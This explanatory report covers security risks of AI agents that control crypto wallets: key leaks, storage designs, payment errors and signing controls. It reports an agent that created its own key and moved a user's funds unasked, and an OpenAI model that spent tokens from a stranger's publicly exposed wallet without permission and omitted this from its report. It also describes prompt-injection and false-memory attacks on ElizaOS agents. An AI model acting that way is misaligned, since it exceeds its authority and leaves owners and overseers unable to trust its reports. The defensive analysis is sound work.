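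An agent may generate a private key without being asked for a new wallet. Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) describes a test in which a user told an agent to buy $2 of tokens on Polymarket, a betting market. The agent's software was built to sign with a whole key, but the user's wallet split its key among several parties, and the agent wrongly concluded that the wallet couldn't sign. It then generated its own key, moved the $2 to the new address and bought the tokens from there. The purchase succeeded, but the user's balance showed zero, and the user found out where the tokens were only by asking.

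Cobo doesn't report that anyone lost the key in this case, but it lists loss as a further risk because such a key may disappear when the session ends. Cobo also sells wallet controls and is describing its own test, so the case shows that an agent can behave this way but not how often agents do. Counting inactive wallets on the ledger wouldn't show how often either, because a wallet with a lost key looks the same as one whose owner is saving.

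Sessions sometimes end unexpectedly. pashpashpash operates Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent away $450,000 in tokens, and recalls in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that an error had made the agent's conversation unusable. Starting a new session erased everything the agent knew from the old one. No key was lost that time, but a key that existed only in the conversation would have been.

A wallet backup protects the money only if it works. The owner should restore it on a separate device while the wallet is still empty, check that it produces the same address, and then send a small amount in and out. If the wallet is needed for only one task, the owner can instead require the agent to return the remaining money before the session closes, but the agent can't do this if it crashes first. A wallet that the owner controls with a separate key is more reliable, because the owner can issue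 new access if the agent loses its own.

An agent that can run code can still create wallets after the key-generation function is removed. In Cobo's test, the signer would have blocked the transfer if it had enforced a list of approved recipients, since the new address wouldn't have been on it.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can test most of this before the wallet holds any money.

- Find the exact function that supplies the random bits, and confirm that it uses the operating system's cryptographic generator or a hardware source. Looking at the keys themselves proves little, because weak ones look random too. The check has to cover the program that actually runs as well as its source code. After the Coldcard thefts, one outside reviewer rebuilt the corrected firmware and matched every byte of code and data to the published version, as Coinkite records. For an existing wallet, ask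 which version created the key, since a seed phrase carries no sign of the software that made it.
- Create a test wallet through the agent and read everything the tool returns, including error messages. If a private key or seed phrase appears anywhere in it, the tool fails.
- Count the wallets. Compare the signer's own list with every address that has received money from the agent, and ask who controls any address that isn't on the list. The agent may have created it. The finished list should go into a permanent register.
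- For each wallet, get the name of a person who is responsible for it and the date when someone last restored its backup. If either is missing, move the money out while somebody can still sign.

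## Keeping private keys from leaking

If an AI agent can read a private key, the key can leak at any time, even if it was randomly generated and safely stored at first. A private key is a short piece of text, and the software that runs an agent routinely copies text from one place to another, so the key can leak without anyone breaking into the wallet.

### Where a key goes after an agent reads it

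Suppose the user keeps the key to the 200-dollar wallet in a .env file, a common place for passwords and settings that a program loads when it starts. A payment to Dana fails, the user asks the agent to find out why, and the agent opens the file. The tool call returns the file's contents, so the key enters the agent's context.

Once an agent reads a private key, the software includes the key in the context it sends to the model at each later step, usually on the model provider's computers. If the agent reads the key at step 3 of a 40-step session, the next 37 requests all contain it, unless the software shortens the conversation first. If the software has the model summarize the conversation to shorten it, the summary may also contain the key.

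The software also saves the conversation as chat history, on the user's disk or in a cloud account. Developers often record debugging traces, which contain the full text of each request, and many send them to an outside company that stores and displays them. Some tracing software removes secrets by looking for their format, but this works badly for blockchain keys. Ethereum private keys and transaction identifiers both have 64 hexadecimal digits, so a filter that looks for this format can't remove the keys without also removing the identifiers that an investigator would need.

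Some agents save notes in long-term memory for later sessions. Princeton University describes experiments in which false instructions planted in an agent's memory persisted into new sessions. A private key saved in that memory would also persist, and could reappear in a conversation unrelated to payments.

The key can reach other people from any of these places. A coding agent may write it into a script and upload the script to a public repository. An agent that answers customers may repeat it in a reply, particularly if a customer's message contains a prompt injection. An agent may also send the key to a service that asks for it. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a case in which a model recommended a malicious service for buying tokens on Pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain. The service required the private key in each request. Legitimate services of this kind receive only signatures,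 so any service that asks for the key is almost certainly malicious.

### Why the owner can't delete or reset a leaked key

Deleting the message removes only the copy the user can see. The model provider may keep its own copy for a time to detect abuse, and the tracing company and the backup service delete theirs on their own schedules. A code repository keeps old versions of deleted files, and other people's copies of the repository don't change. Even an owner who deleted every copy couldn't know whether someone had already read one. Copying a key leaves no mark on the ledger, so the owner may not learn of the leak until the theft.

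If a private key leaks, the owner has to create a new key, which has a new address, and move the money there before a thief takes it. If a seed phrase leaks, the owner has to do this for every account the phrase controls. The owner can change a leaked password because a company can replace the record it checks the password against, but an ordinary blockchain address has no such record. The key itself determines the address and can sign for it for as long as the address exists.

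The old address remains dangerous after the owner has emptied it. Customers may keep sending payments to it, and the thief can take them. If the old address has an allowance of 1,000 USDC from the main wallet, the thief can take that too until the owner cancels the allowance.

A smart-contract wallet lets its owner remove a leaked key and keep the same address, because a program on the blockchain holds the money and stores a list of the keys it accepts. Since 2025, Ethereum has also let ordinary accounts run such a program, but the original key keeps full control of the account, so this doesn't help if that key leaks.

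### Keys in configuration files

Many developers put secrets in plain files because the instructions tell them to. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro and found that 9,294 (48%) recommended a .env file for passing secrets to the server. The alternative they describe, writing the secret directly into another plain configuration file, is no safer. Either file tends to hold the credentials for every service the agent uses, so a thief who copies it gets them all. The study counted recommendations rather than leaks, and Trend Micro sells products that look for exposed secrets. Still, a developer who follows the instructions for a typical server will probably end up with secrets in an unprotected file.

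OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, can leak private keys if its owner misconfigures its web interface and exposes it to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that outsiders can then read the complete configuration file, including signing keys, along with months of private messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). He said a cursory search had turned up hundreds of exposed servers, but he gave no count of wallets among them, and a cursory search is a poor basis for estimating the total. Because the messages are exposed too, keeping a key out of the .env file doesn't protect it if the owner pastes it into the chat instead.

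### Tools that leak what they can read

The most detailed measurements concern agent skills, packages of written instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a large marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, then ran 3,156 suspicious skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. They ran each skill three times under ordinary conditions and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials, about 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless.

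Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed credentials in console logs, debugging output or similar responses. A developer adds a line that prints an access token during testing and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on a screen or in a local log, but an agent's software captures printed output and adds it to the context, from which it travels to all the places described above. A key can therefore enter the context without a request from the user or the model.

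Malicious text made the problem worse. Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking in normal use, but 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and exposed credentials after processing an attacker's instructions. An owner who tested one of those skills only on harmless text would probably have considered it safe.

The study also found 107 skills in which the developer had written a credential directly into the published files. In 72% of these, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues infer that the assistants spread insecure habits. That may be right, but they don't report how many of the other skills were written with AI help. If that share is also about 72%, the figure is not evidence that the assistants made leaks more likely.

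Most developers removed the published credentials after the researchers contacted them, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. The hardcoded credentials were mainly API keys, tokens and passwords, which the issuing company can cancel, whereas nobody can cancel a leaked wallet key.

A malicious tool can steal a key even when the developer has made no mistake. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool on the user's device runs with the agent's access to files, including the .env file, so it can read a key there without the key appearing in the conversation. They built thousands of malicious tools and used them to test malware scanners and several products designed for agent tools. The scanners missed many of the malicious tools and also flagged harmless ones, so a clean scan is weak grounds for installing a tool on a machine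 that holds a wallet key. Because the tools came from a laboratory, the results don't show how many are in circulation. The 83 malicious skills in the marketplace sample, about one in 200, are better evidence of that.

An owner can look for accidental leaks with a small version of the method used by Chen and colleagues, who gave each skill fake credentials with a unique marker to make copies recognisable. The owner can put the key of an empty test wallet where the real one would go, run the agent on typical tasks, and search the chat history, traces, memory and repositories for that key. This will show whether the agent's own software spreads the key, but it won't find copies held by a model provider or a thief. The owner should never put money in the test wallet afterwards.

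### Relays between the agent and the model

Many agents reach model providers through a relay (or router), like the one in Spark's account of a leaked key. A relay may be cheaper, it makes switching models easy, and it can reach providers that don't serve the user's country.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a relay can read everything that passes through it. Web encryption covers one connection at a time. The agent's connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the provider. The relay therefore has the prompts, the tool results and any credentials in them as plain text. Relays normally work this way, and the user can't tell from outside whether the operator keeps a copy.

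Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones using canary credentials, which have no legitimate user, so any activity reveals a leak. Seventeen relays touched planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one drained ether from a planted private key. Nine relays inserted malicious code into the replies they passed back. An agent that runs such code runs it on the user's own machine, which could expose a key stored there even if the key never enters the agent's context.

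Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), which he rewrote from the paper's full text after correcting errors in an earlier version, puts the loss from the planted wallet at under $50. MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reproduces a post by Chaofan Shou, who co-wrote the paper, which mentions 26 relays and says that one "drained our client $500k wallet". The 26 looks like the sum of the nine and the seventeen. The post offers no evidence for the client's loss, which isn't a result of the experiment. The $500,000 loss that Spark reported probably comes from this claim.

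The rate of about 4% (17 of 400) is best read as a minimum for those free relays, because an operator can copy a key and wait to use it without giving any sign. Crosley reports that none of the 28 paid relays used a planted credential, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. He also notes that most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and that the study left out enterprise services, so these rates may not apply to a relay that a company uses under contract.

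Even a user who chooses an honest relay may expose credentials, because that relay may forward requests through others. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the user normally configures only the first relay in a chain and can't see the rest. Liu and colleagues ran poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people's traffic began to flow through them and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking its user.

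Running one's own relay avoids relying on an unknown operator but adds software to maintain. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, and that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

Xie and colleagues propose a relay whose operator can't read the messages passing through it. The relay handles the plain text inside a secure enclave, a region of a processor that the rest of the computer can't inspect, and the user's software checks which program is running there before it sends anything. In their tests, this blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined and added about six milliseconds per request. The model provider still receives the full text, as it would over a direct connection, so the design doesn't make it safe to put a key in a prompt.

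### Five ways to store a key

Storing the key where the agent can't access it blocks most of these paths. The common storage methods differ in who can still obtain the key and who can still obtain a signature. Vendors tend to mention signatures less in their sales material.

| Where the key is | Who can still obtain the key | Who can still obtain a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable or .env file | The agent, if it can run commands or read files; any tool with the same permissions; anyone who gets the file or a log that contains the key | Anyone who has the key |
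| Secret manager | Any program with permission to fetch the key; anyone who steals that program's login; some administrators | Anyone who has the key, or who can give orders to the program that fetched it |
| Hardware security module | Normally nobody, if the owner has disabled export | Any person or program with permission to call the device |
| Secure enclave | Normally nobody, unless the program inside offers export or the chip has a flaw | Anyone who can log in to the enclave, within the rules it enforces |
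| Key split among several parties | Enough of the parties acting together, or a thief who robs enough of them | Anyone whose requests enough of the parties accept |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any program it launches normally receives a copy, so if the agent's software has the key in its environment, so does every command the agent runs. Moving a key from a .env file into an environment variable therefore removes one file but adds little other protection.

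A secret manager is a service that encrypts secrets, checks who may fetch them and records each request. However, it hands over the whole secret. Oliveira and Fiser wrote a script that keeps a credential in the operating system's own vault and retrieves it when an MCP server starts. This gets rid of the plain file, but the script then passes the credential to the server as an environment variable. For a wallet, only the signer should have permission to fetch the key, and the agent should have no login to the secret manager. Many secret managers can also replace passwords on a schedule, so a stolen one soon stops working. Replacing an ordinary blockchain key, however, would mean moving the money to a new address each time.

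A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and signs with them internally. Programs send it data to sign and get back a signature. The buyer has to check whether it supports the chosen blockchain's signature method and who can make backups, because a backup that restores the key on another device creates another way to spend the money. A general-purpose module usually receives only a hash, a short fingerprint of the transaction. The hash doesn't reveal the recipient or the amount, so these have to be checked before the request reaches the device.

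An enclave can do both jobs, because it runs an ordinary program that can read the transaction, apply rules and sign. *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), from MetaMask, the maker of a popular wallet, describes a design with two keys. The agent holds one, which only proves who is making a request. The enclave uses the other, the account key that controls the money, and returns only signatures and a record of its decision. The enclave's rules can cap spending, restrict recipients' contracts and require a person's approval for unusual activity.

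The design's export function weakens this separation. The agent's key can be used to request an encrypted copy of the account key and to decrypt it. The encrypted copy is stored in a database outside the enclave, so by this description a thief who stole both the agent's key and the database could recover the account key, bypassing the enclave and its rules. An owner who adopts such a design should ask the vendor to remove the export function and to explain what else can decrypt the stored copy.

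An enclave's security also depends on the chip and the program inside it. A user can check the enclave's attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program. Xie and colleagues caution that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. They add that attackers can sometimes extract secrets through side channels, physical effects such as timing that reveal what a processor is doing.

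Splitting a key avoids relying on a single machine. In the simplest version, two parties each hold a random-looking number, and the key is the sum of the two (wrapping around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock). Someone who has only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key. The parties can sign by exchanging messages, without ever assembling the key in one place. Other versions need any two of three shares, or three of five, so that one lost share doesn't lock up the money.

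Splitting also partly solves the problem of resetting a key. If a thief copies only one of the two shares, the parties can add a random number to one share and subtract it from the other. The sum is the same, so the address doesn't change, but the stolen share can no longer be combined with the other party's new share to recover the key. This works only if the parties act before the thief gets the second share, and if they destroy the old shares.

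Splitting a key into shares slows signing. MetaMask says that signing takes four to five seconds when five computers hold the shares, and prefers an enclave for that reason. The delay wouldn't matter when paying an invoice, but it might when trading. Splitting also adds little protection if all the shares are in one company's cloud account, because a thief with one administrator's login could then reach them all.

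### An agent can empty a wallet without the key

These measures protect the key from being copied, but they don't limit what it can be used to sign. Suppose the 200-dollar wallet's key is in a hardware security module with export disabled, and the agent may request any signature. If instructions in a malicious invoice trick the agent into sending the whole balance to a stranger, the module signs the transfer and the money is gone, even though the key never leaked. Splitting the key among five parties doesn't prevent this if all five sign whatever the agent sends.

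Isolation still improves the owner's position. Say the signer enforces a limit of 20 dollars a day. A thief who has copied the key doesn't use the signer, so the limit doesn't apply, and the thief can take 200 dollars at once. A thief who has only hijacked the agent has to go through the signer, and can take 60 dollars if nobody notices for three days. The owner can then withdraw the agent's permission and keep using the same address, after cancelling any allowances and outstanding signatures that the thief obtained. (A smart-contract wallet can enforce the limit on the blockchain itself, in which case it also binds someone who steals the agent's key.)

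The agent can also leave signing to the user, as in a sample system from Google Cloud where it only prepares transactions. Such an agent does not hold the key and cannot get a signature on its own, but it still chooses the transaction that the user sees.

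## How a prompt becomes a wrong transaction

When an agent makes a wrong payment, the mistake usually happens before the transaction is signed, when the agent turns someone's words into a recipient, a token and an amount.

### What a person does before paying

Suppose a bookkeeper gets the message "Pay Dana the usual for the logo." She knows two people called Dana, so she works out which one designs logos. She checks the last invoice for the usual amount and currency. If the new invoice is for 2,000 dollars instead of 20, she stops, because Dana has never charged that much. If it comes from an unfamiliar email address and gives new payment details, she phones Dana on the number she already has. If she still isn't sure, she asks her boss and pays tomorrow.

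A language model can do all of this, but the software around it doesn't check whether it has. A payment function needs an exact address and amount, and it runs as soon as the model supplies them. The tool call looks the same whether the model guessed which Dana the user meant or had enough information to tell.

Recognizing an absurd amount requires knowing what is normal. A bookkeeper remembers a year of invoices, while a model in a new session has only its training and whatever the software puts in its context. The figure 20,000,000 could be a correct payment of 20 dollars, expressed in base units, or a disastrous payment of 20 million tokens.

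Doubting a stranger is also harder for a model. The bookkeeper knows her boss's voice and who employs her, but a model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same context. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to check with again, and its developer may also have told it to finish tasks without interrupting the user.

The crypto news site HodlFM reports that when Nik Pash gave his agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet in February 2026, he posted that he had "Told him make no mistakes". An instruction like this may make a model check its work more often, but it doesn't give the model the number of decimal places a token has or yesterday's wallet balance. A payment calculated from a wrong balance will still look correct to the model. "Ask me before any payment over 50 dollars" is a better instruction because the model can check whether it applies, though the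 model may still fail to follow it.

### Errors in the amount

Software converts an amount into base units by multiplying it by 10^*d*, where *d* is the token's number of decimal places. If the software assumes *a* decimal places instead, the payment is wrong by a factor of 10^(*a* − *d*). For an intended payment of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Decimal places the token has | Decimal places the software assumes | Base units in the transaction | Amount the transaction orders |
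|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 20,000,000 | 20 tokens |
| 6 | 9 | 20,000,000,000 | 20,000 tokens |
| 6 | 18 | 20,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 20 trillion tokens |
| 18 | 6 | 20,000,000 | 0.00000000002 tokens |

The largest errors are often harmless, because the token's contract rejects a transfer of more than the wallet holds. A wallet with 200 dollars in USDC can't send 20 trillion dollars, or even 20,000. But if the agent makes the thousandfold error on a 15-cent payment for data, the wallet sends 150 dollars. In a wallet with 50,000 dollars, the same error would go through on any payment of up to 50 dollars. A small balance reduces both the number of unit errors that can succeed and the amount each one can lose.

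The transaction with the last error in the table also goes through. Dana receives almost nothing, but the network reports success and the agent tells the user that it has paid her. If she complains, the agent may look up the transaction and assure her that the money arrived.

The number of decimal places can differ between versions of the same token. USDC has six on Ethereum, but the version issued by the exchange Binance on its own network, BNB Smart Chain, has eighteen. For a payment of 20 USDC on Ethereum, some payment functions take "20" and convert it to the token's smallest unit themselves, while others take "20000000". A model that confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of a million.

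An agent can also confuse an amount of a token with its dollar value. If ether costs 2,000 dollars, "send Dana 20 in ether" should produce a payment of 20 dollars, or 0.01 ether. A model that sends 20 ether instead has sent 40,000 dollars' worth.

An agent can also send the wrong amount because it relies on an outdated balance. Suppose the agent reads a balance of 200 dollars in the morning, and a subscription then takes 80. In the afternoon the user says, "Keep 100 dollars and send the rest to my savings." The agent should send 20 dollars, but if it uses the morning's figure, it sends 100 and leaves 20.

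### Errors in the token, network, address or request

Anyone can create a token and call it USDC. Only the contract address distinguishes the real token from copies, and scammers send worthless copies to strangers' wallets. If a customer pays with a copy and then asks for a refund, an agent that identifies tokens by name could send back real money.

The same address can exist on many networks. If Dana's invoice asks for payment on Base and the agent pays on Ethereum, the transaction is valid and the money arrives at her address there. She can collect it if she holds the key herself. If the address belongs to an exchange that accepts her deposits only on Base, she has to ask the exchange to recover the money, and it may refuse or charge a fee.

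An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and a model that writes one out can change a digit or invent the whole address. The pattern of capital and lowercase letters acts as a checksum, which only about one mistyped address in 4,000 passes by chance. But an address written entirely in lowercase has no checksum, and some software doesn't verify checksums. Money sent to an invented address is almost certainly lost, because nobody is likely to have the key. The checksum also doesn't detect a valid address that belongs to the wrong person. Thieves create addresses that begin and end like one the victim has paid before, then make them appear in the wallet's history, where a hurried person or an agent may copy the wrong one.

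Finally, the agent may treat a question as an order. Romandini and colleagues classify blockchain agents by whether they take the user's input as a question to answer, an instruction to follow or a goal to achieve. Agents that take it as a question typically have read-only access, so a misunderstanding can't move money. But a user may give the same agent all three kinds of input. "What would happen if I sent Dana the other 180 dollars?" calls for a simulation. If the agent can also make payments and the model misses the "if", the agent will send Dana the money.

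### Lobstar Wilde

The best-known mistaken payment by an agent happened on 22 February 2026. Pash, an OpenAI employee, had launched the agent, Lobstar Wilde, a few days earlier using OpenClaw. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it $50,000 in SOL, access to trading services, an account on X, and files for its identity and long-term notes. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million. Pash wrote that he had focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy.

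Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, which also received fees from trading in the token. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, often with an insult. Then a user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment.

SolanaFloor puts the intended gift at $300 to $320 in tokens, roughly the price of 4 SOL. The agent instead sent its entire LOBSTAR balance, 52,439,283 tokens according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026). The recipient sold them about fifteen minutes later for around $40,000.

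Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. ForkLog gives about $250,000, HodlFM $441,788, and Noelle (2026), in *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, about $450,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* attributes the range to a price rise after the transfer, but HodlFM gives $441,788 as the value at the time of the transfer.

All of these figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, which ranged from about 0.48 to 0.86 cents per token. The recipient got less than 0.08 cents each, because a new token has few buyers and a large sale pushes down the price. The $40,000 is therefore the best evidence of what the tokens would have fetched in a quick sale, although Pash might have got more by selling slowly. He also hadn't paid for them. According to SolanaFloor, trading fees and renewed interest in the token had reportedly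 brought the wallet's balance above $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

An X user called Branch suggested early on that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had sent a thousand times as many because LOBSTAR has six decimal places and USDC has nine. USDC also has six, but SOL has nine, so he may have confused the two. The arithmetic works with SOL's nine decimal places, because 52,439.283 tokens then come to 52,439,283,000,000 base units, which is 52,439,283 tokens at six. At the reported prices, 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $450, a range that includes the price of 4 SOL.

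Branch's theory has trouble explaining why the agent sent its entire holding. A decimal error would have caused this only if a thousand times the intended gift happened to equal the wallet's balance. Branch also seems to have calculated the intended amount from the amount sent. If so, the match between the two is not evidence for the theory.

Pash, who also writes as pashpashpash, instead blamed the crash that had erased the agent's conversation. In a retrospective summarised by SolanaFloor, he traced the crash to a tool name that was too long. The agent's notes, still on disk, recorded its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not that the wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. The agent bought a small amount for the gift, checked the balance, treated the whole balance as that purchase, and sent it all.

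This is the better account because it explains why the whole balance went. It also means that the agent checked its balance and read it correctly but lacked the bookkeeper's sense of a normal amount. At the reported prices, 300 dollars would have bought roughly 35,000 to 63,000 tokens, so 52 million could not have come from that purchase.

Some doubt remains because Pash's explanation depends on session records that outsiders can't check. The public ledger shows the time and size of the transfer, but not why the agent made it. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, though HodlFM says there is no public confirmation of this. The agent's own statement is little help. It wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars", which was either a joke or another confusion of units, while Marino and Juels give the intended tip as $100.

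Reports also disagree about whether the agent was deceived. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the loss to a misunderstood request, while the news site Infobae faults the agent for not considering whether the stranger's story was plausible. Chloe reports that Pash says it wasn't prompt injection. The agent told the stranger it would laugh if the uncle died, so sympathy probably wasn't the deciding factor. Doubting the story would have prevented this transfer, but an agent with the same false belief about its balance could have made the same mistake with an honest request.

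### Prompt injection and false memories

Treasure David asked for a gift and the agent chose the amount, but in a prompt injection the attacker's text can specify the whole payment. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* using ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade and use social media. They gave an agent a wallet and told it to post on X and answer replies. The agent received a reply with instructions to transfer 0.001 ether and did so, first on a test network and then with real money.

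ElizaOS kept the private key away from the model, but the wallet function didn't check who was making the request. Mao and colleagues describe such failures as crossing from one layer of the system to another, starting in the model's reasoning and ending in the wallet, whose own defences they bypass. Romandini and colleagues mention that ElizaOS can score a proposed operation for risk, based on the token's performance and market conditions, and block it. Such a score could catch a dubious token, but it probably wouldn't stop a transfer of ordinary ether to the wrong person.

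Patlan and colleagues found that labelling outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped the simple attack. This defence failed when the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, because the earlier payment made the attacker's request look like normal business.

The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS saved conversations from every user and platform in one database and supplied them as context for later requests. The researchers planted a false history in that database by sending a message on the chat service Discord. When a user later asked the agent on X to send ether, the money went to the attacker's address. That user's request contained nothing suspicious, so filtering it would not have helped. The agent had no way to check which entries in its memory were genuine.

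To measure how often such attacks work, the team built a set of tests called CrAIBench. The main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. The researchers tested agents based on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They placed the same core malicious text either in data the agent fetched or in what the software presented as the agent's memory. The version in fetched data had more persuasive wording around it, while the false memory had only a neutral introduction. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

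False memories worked better than attacks through fetched data on every model, and they succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced one. Attacks through fetched data almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Patlan and colleagues also compared a basic set of standing instructions with one that warned the agent about harmful instructions and one that told it to get the user's explicit confirmation before any financial transaction. The stricter instructions greatly reduced attacks through fetched data but were much less effective against false memories. With the subtlest false memories, agents often went ahead even when they were supposed to ask first. Some of those memories were false records that the user had already approved the action. The model still has to judge whether the user has confirmed, so a false record can lead it to proceed without asking.

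The 55.1% success rate applies only once a false memory is in place. An attacker first has to plant it, so the overall chance of a successful theft is lower, and probably much lower for an agent that keeps each user's memory separate and doesn't interact with strangers.

### The AIxbt theft

In March 2025, an attacker broke into the dashboard of the trading agent AIxbt and prompted the agent to send ether worth $106,200, according to HodlFM. Marino and Juels count this as an injected command, but unlike the ElizaOS attackers, this attacker had access to the controls an operator uses to give the agent orders.

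The dashboard's security failed, so even a model that ignored every instruction from strangers could have paid. To protect against this, an owner needs a limit that nobody can change from the dashboard, or an approval that goes through a different login.

### Would better models solve the problem?

Patlan and colleagues found that the more capable models in their tests resisted both kinds of attack better, and that training a model against such attacks helped even more. They further trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on examples that included false memories. Out of 121 attacks on simpler, single-step tasks, the number that succeeded fell from 103 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). However, the training examples used the same general kind of attack as the test, and attackers would look for a different one.

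The trained model also made errors when it wasn't under attack, completing 27 of the 31 single-step tasks (87.1%). The four failures weren't necessarily wrong payments, since an agent can also fail by doing nothing.

All the models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, so neither 55.1% nor 1.7% is a fair estimate for an agent built on a current model. The rate also depends on the agent's tools, memory and instructions. An agent's owner can measure its rate by running the complete agent on a test network, with the kinds of payment it will make and a few of the traps described above.

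A short test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes *n* test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 100 perfect payments, that is 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 perfect payments. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 payments.

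A low error rate is less reassuring when somebody is attacking, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 82%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that rejects one message will probably reject a similar one, but an attacker can vary the wording.

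Some errors come from missing information rather than a lack of ability. No model can tell which Dana the user means if nothing in its context identifies her, though a better model is more likely to ask. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens because of a software crash. A more capable model would have had the same gap in its memory, though it might have noticed that 52 million was implausible.

A capable model may also consider whether it has permission and reach the wrong answer. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident on 26 June 2026 in which OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The model needed test tokens for the network fees, but the prompt didn't give it a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens,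 the model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens, and used them.

The cost was trivial because the tokens had little real-world value, but the model's reasoning is more worrying. Internal logs showed that the model considered whether it had permission to use the account, then decided that spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission. A more capable model might make fewer arithmetic errors but still reason this way, and it might be better at finding money.

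The model completed the task but left the unauthorised spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered it three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

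## Approving, signing and broadcasting a transaction

Before money can move, the agent has to prepare a transaction, a person or program has to approve it, the signer has to sign it, and a computer has to broadcast it. A wrong transaction does no harm while it is only a draft, because the owner can discard it. It is harder to stop once signed, and harder still once broadcast. Many tools do all four steps in one call, so no one can intervene between them.

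The common Ethereum libraries encourage this. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, which introduces a rival library designed for agents, notes that the older ones were designed for developers who review each transaction before signing. It gives the example of a single sendTransaction call with no spending limit or approval step. That was reasonable when a programmer chose the recipient and amount, and so had already approved the payment, but when a model chooses them, there may be no human approval at all.

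When approving, signing and broadcasting are separate functions, an approval can apply to one exact draft of a transaction. Before signing, the signer compares the hash of the transaction it received with the hash of the approved draft. If the agent has changed the amount or the recipient since approval, the hashes differ and the signer rejects the transaction. Changing the network fee also changes the hash, so the owner may want a rule that allows small fee increases without a new approval.

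### Accidental broadcast

An Ethereum key has the same address on the live network and on every test network, and the same code runs on all of them. Often the only difference is one line in a configuration file, which gives the web address of the computer that receives the transactions. If a developer copies the live configuration into a test environment, every test payment spends real money. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a similar error among the reasons its coding agent might do damage, in which the agent mistakes a resource that other people depend on for one used only for testing.

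A mix-up between networks can be hard to spot afterwards. Tatum warns that a query to the wrong network usually returns empty data instead of an error. An agent that looks on the test network for a payment it made on the live one will find nothing and may conclude that the payment never went out.

The simplest protection is to give the test agent its own key and never send real money to that key's address. A misdirected test then fails for lack of funds.

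A misleading function name can also cause an accidental broadcast. Ethereum software has one standard request that signs a transaction and returns it, and another that signs and broadcasts it. A toolkit's developer can put the second request inside a function called "sign" or "confirm". The model chooses functions by their names and descriptions, so it has no indication that this one broadcasts. A reviewer can check for this by calling the function on a test network and seeing whether the ledger changes.

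A permit is a signed message that grants a token allowance to whoever it names. Like an x402 authorisation, it can take effect without the agent sending a transaction, so a tool that only signs messages may need the same controls as one that sends payments.

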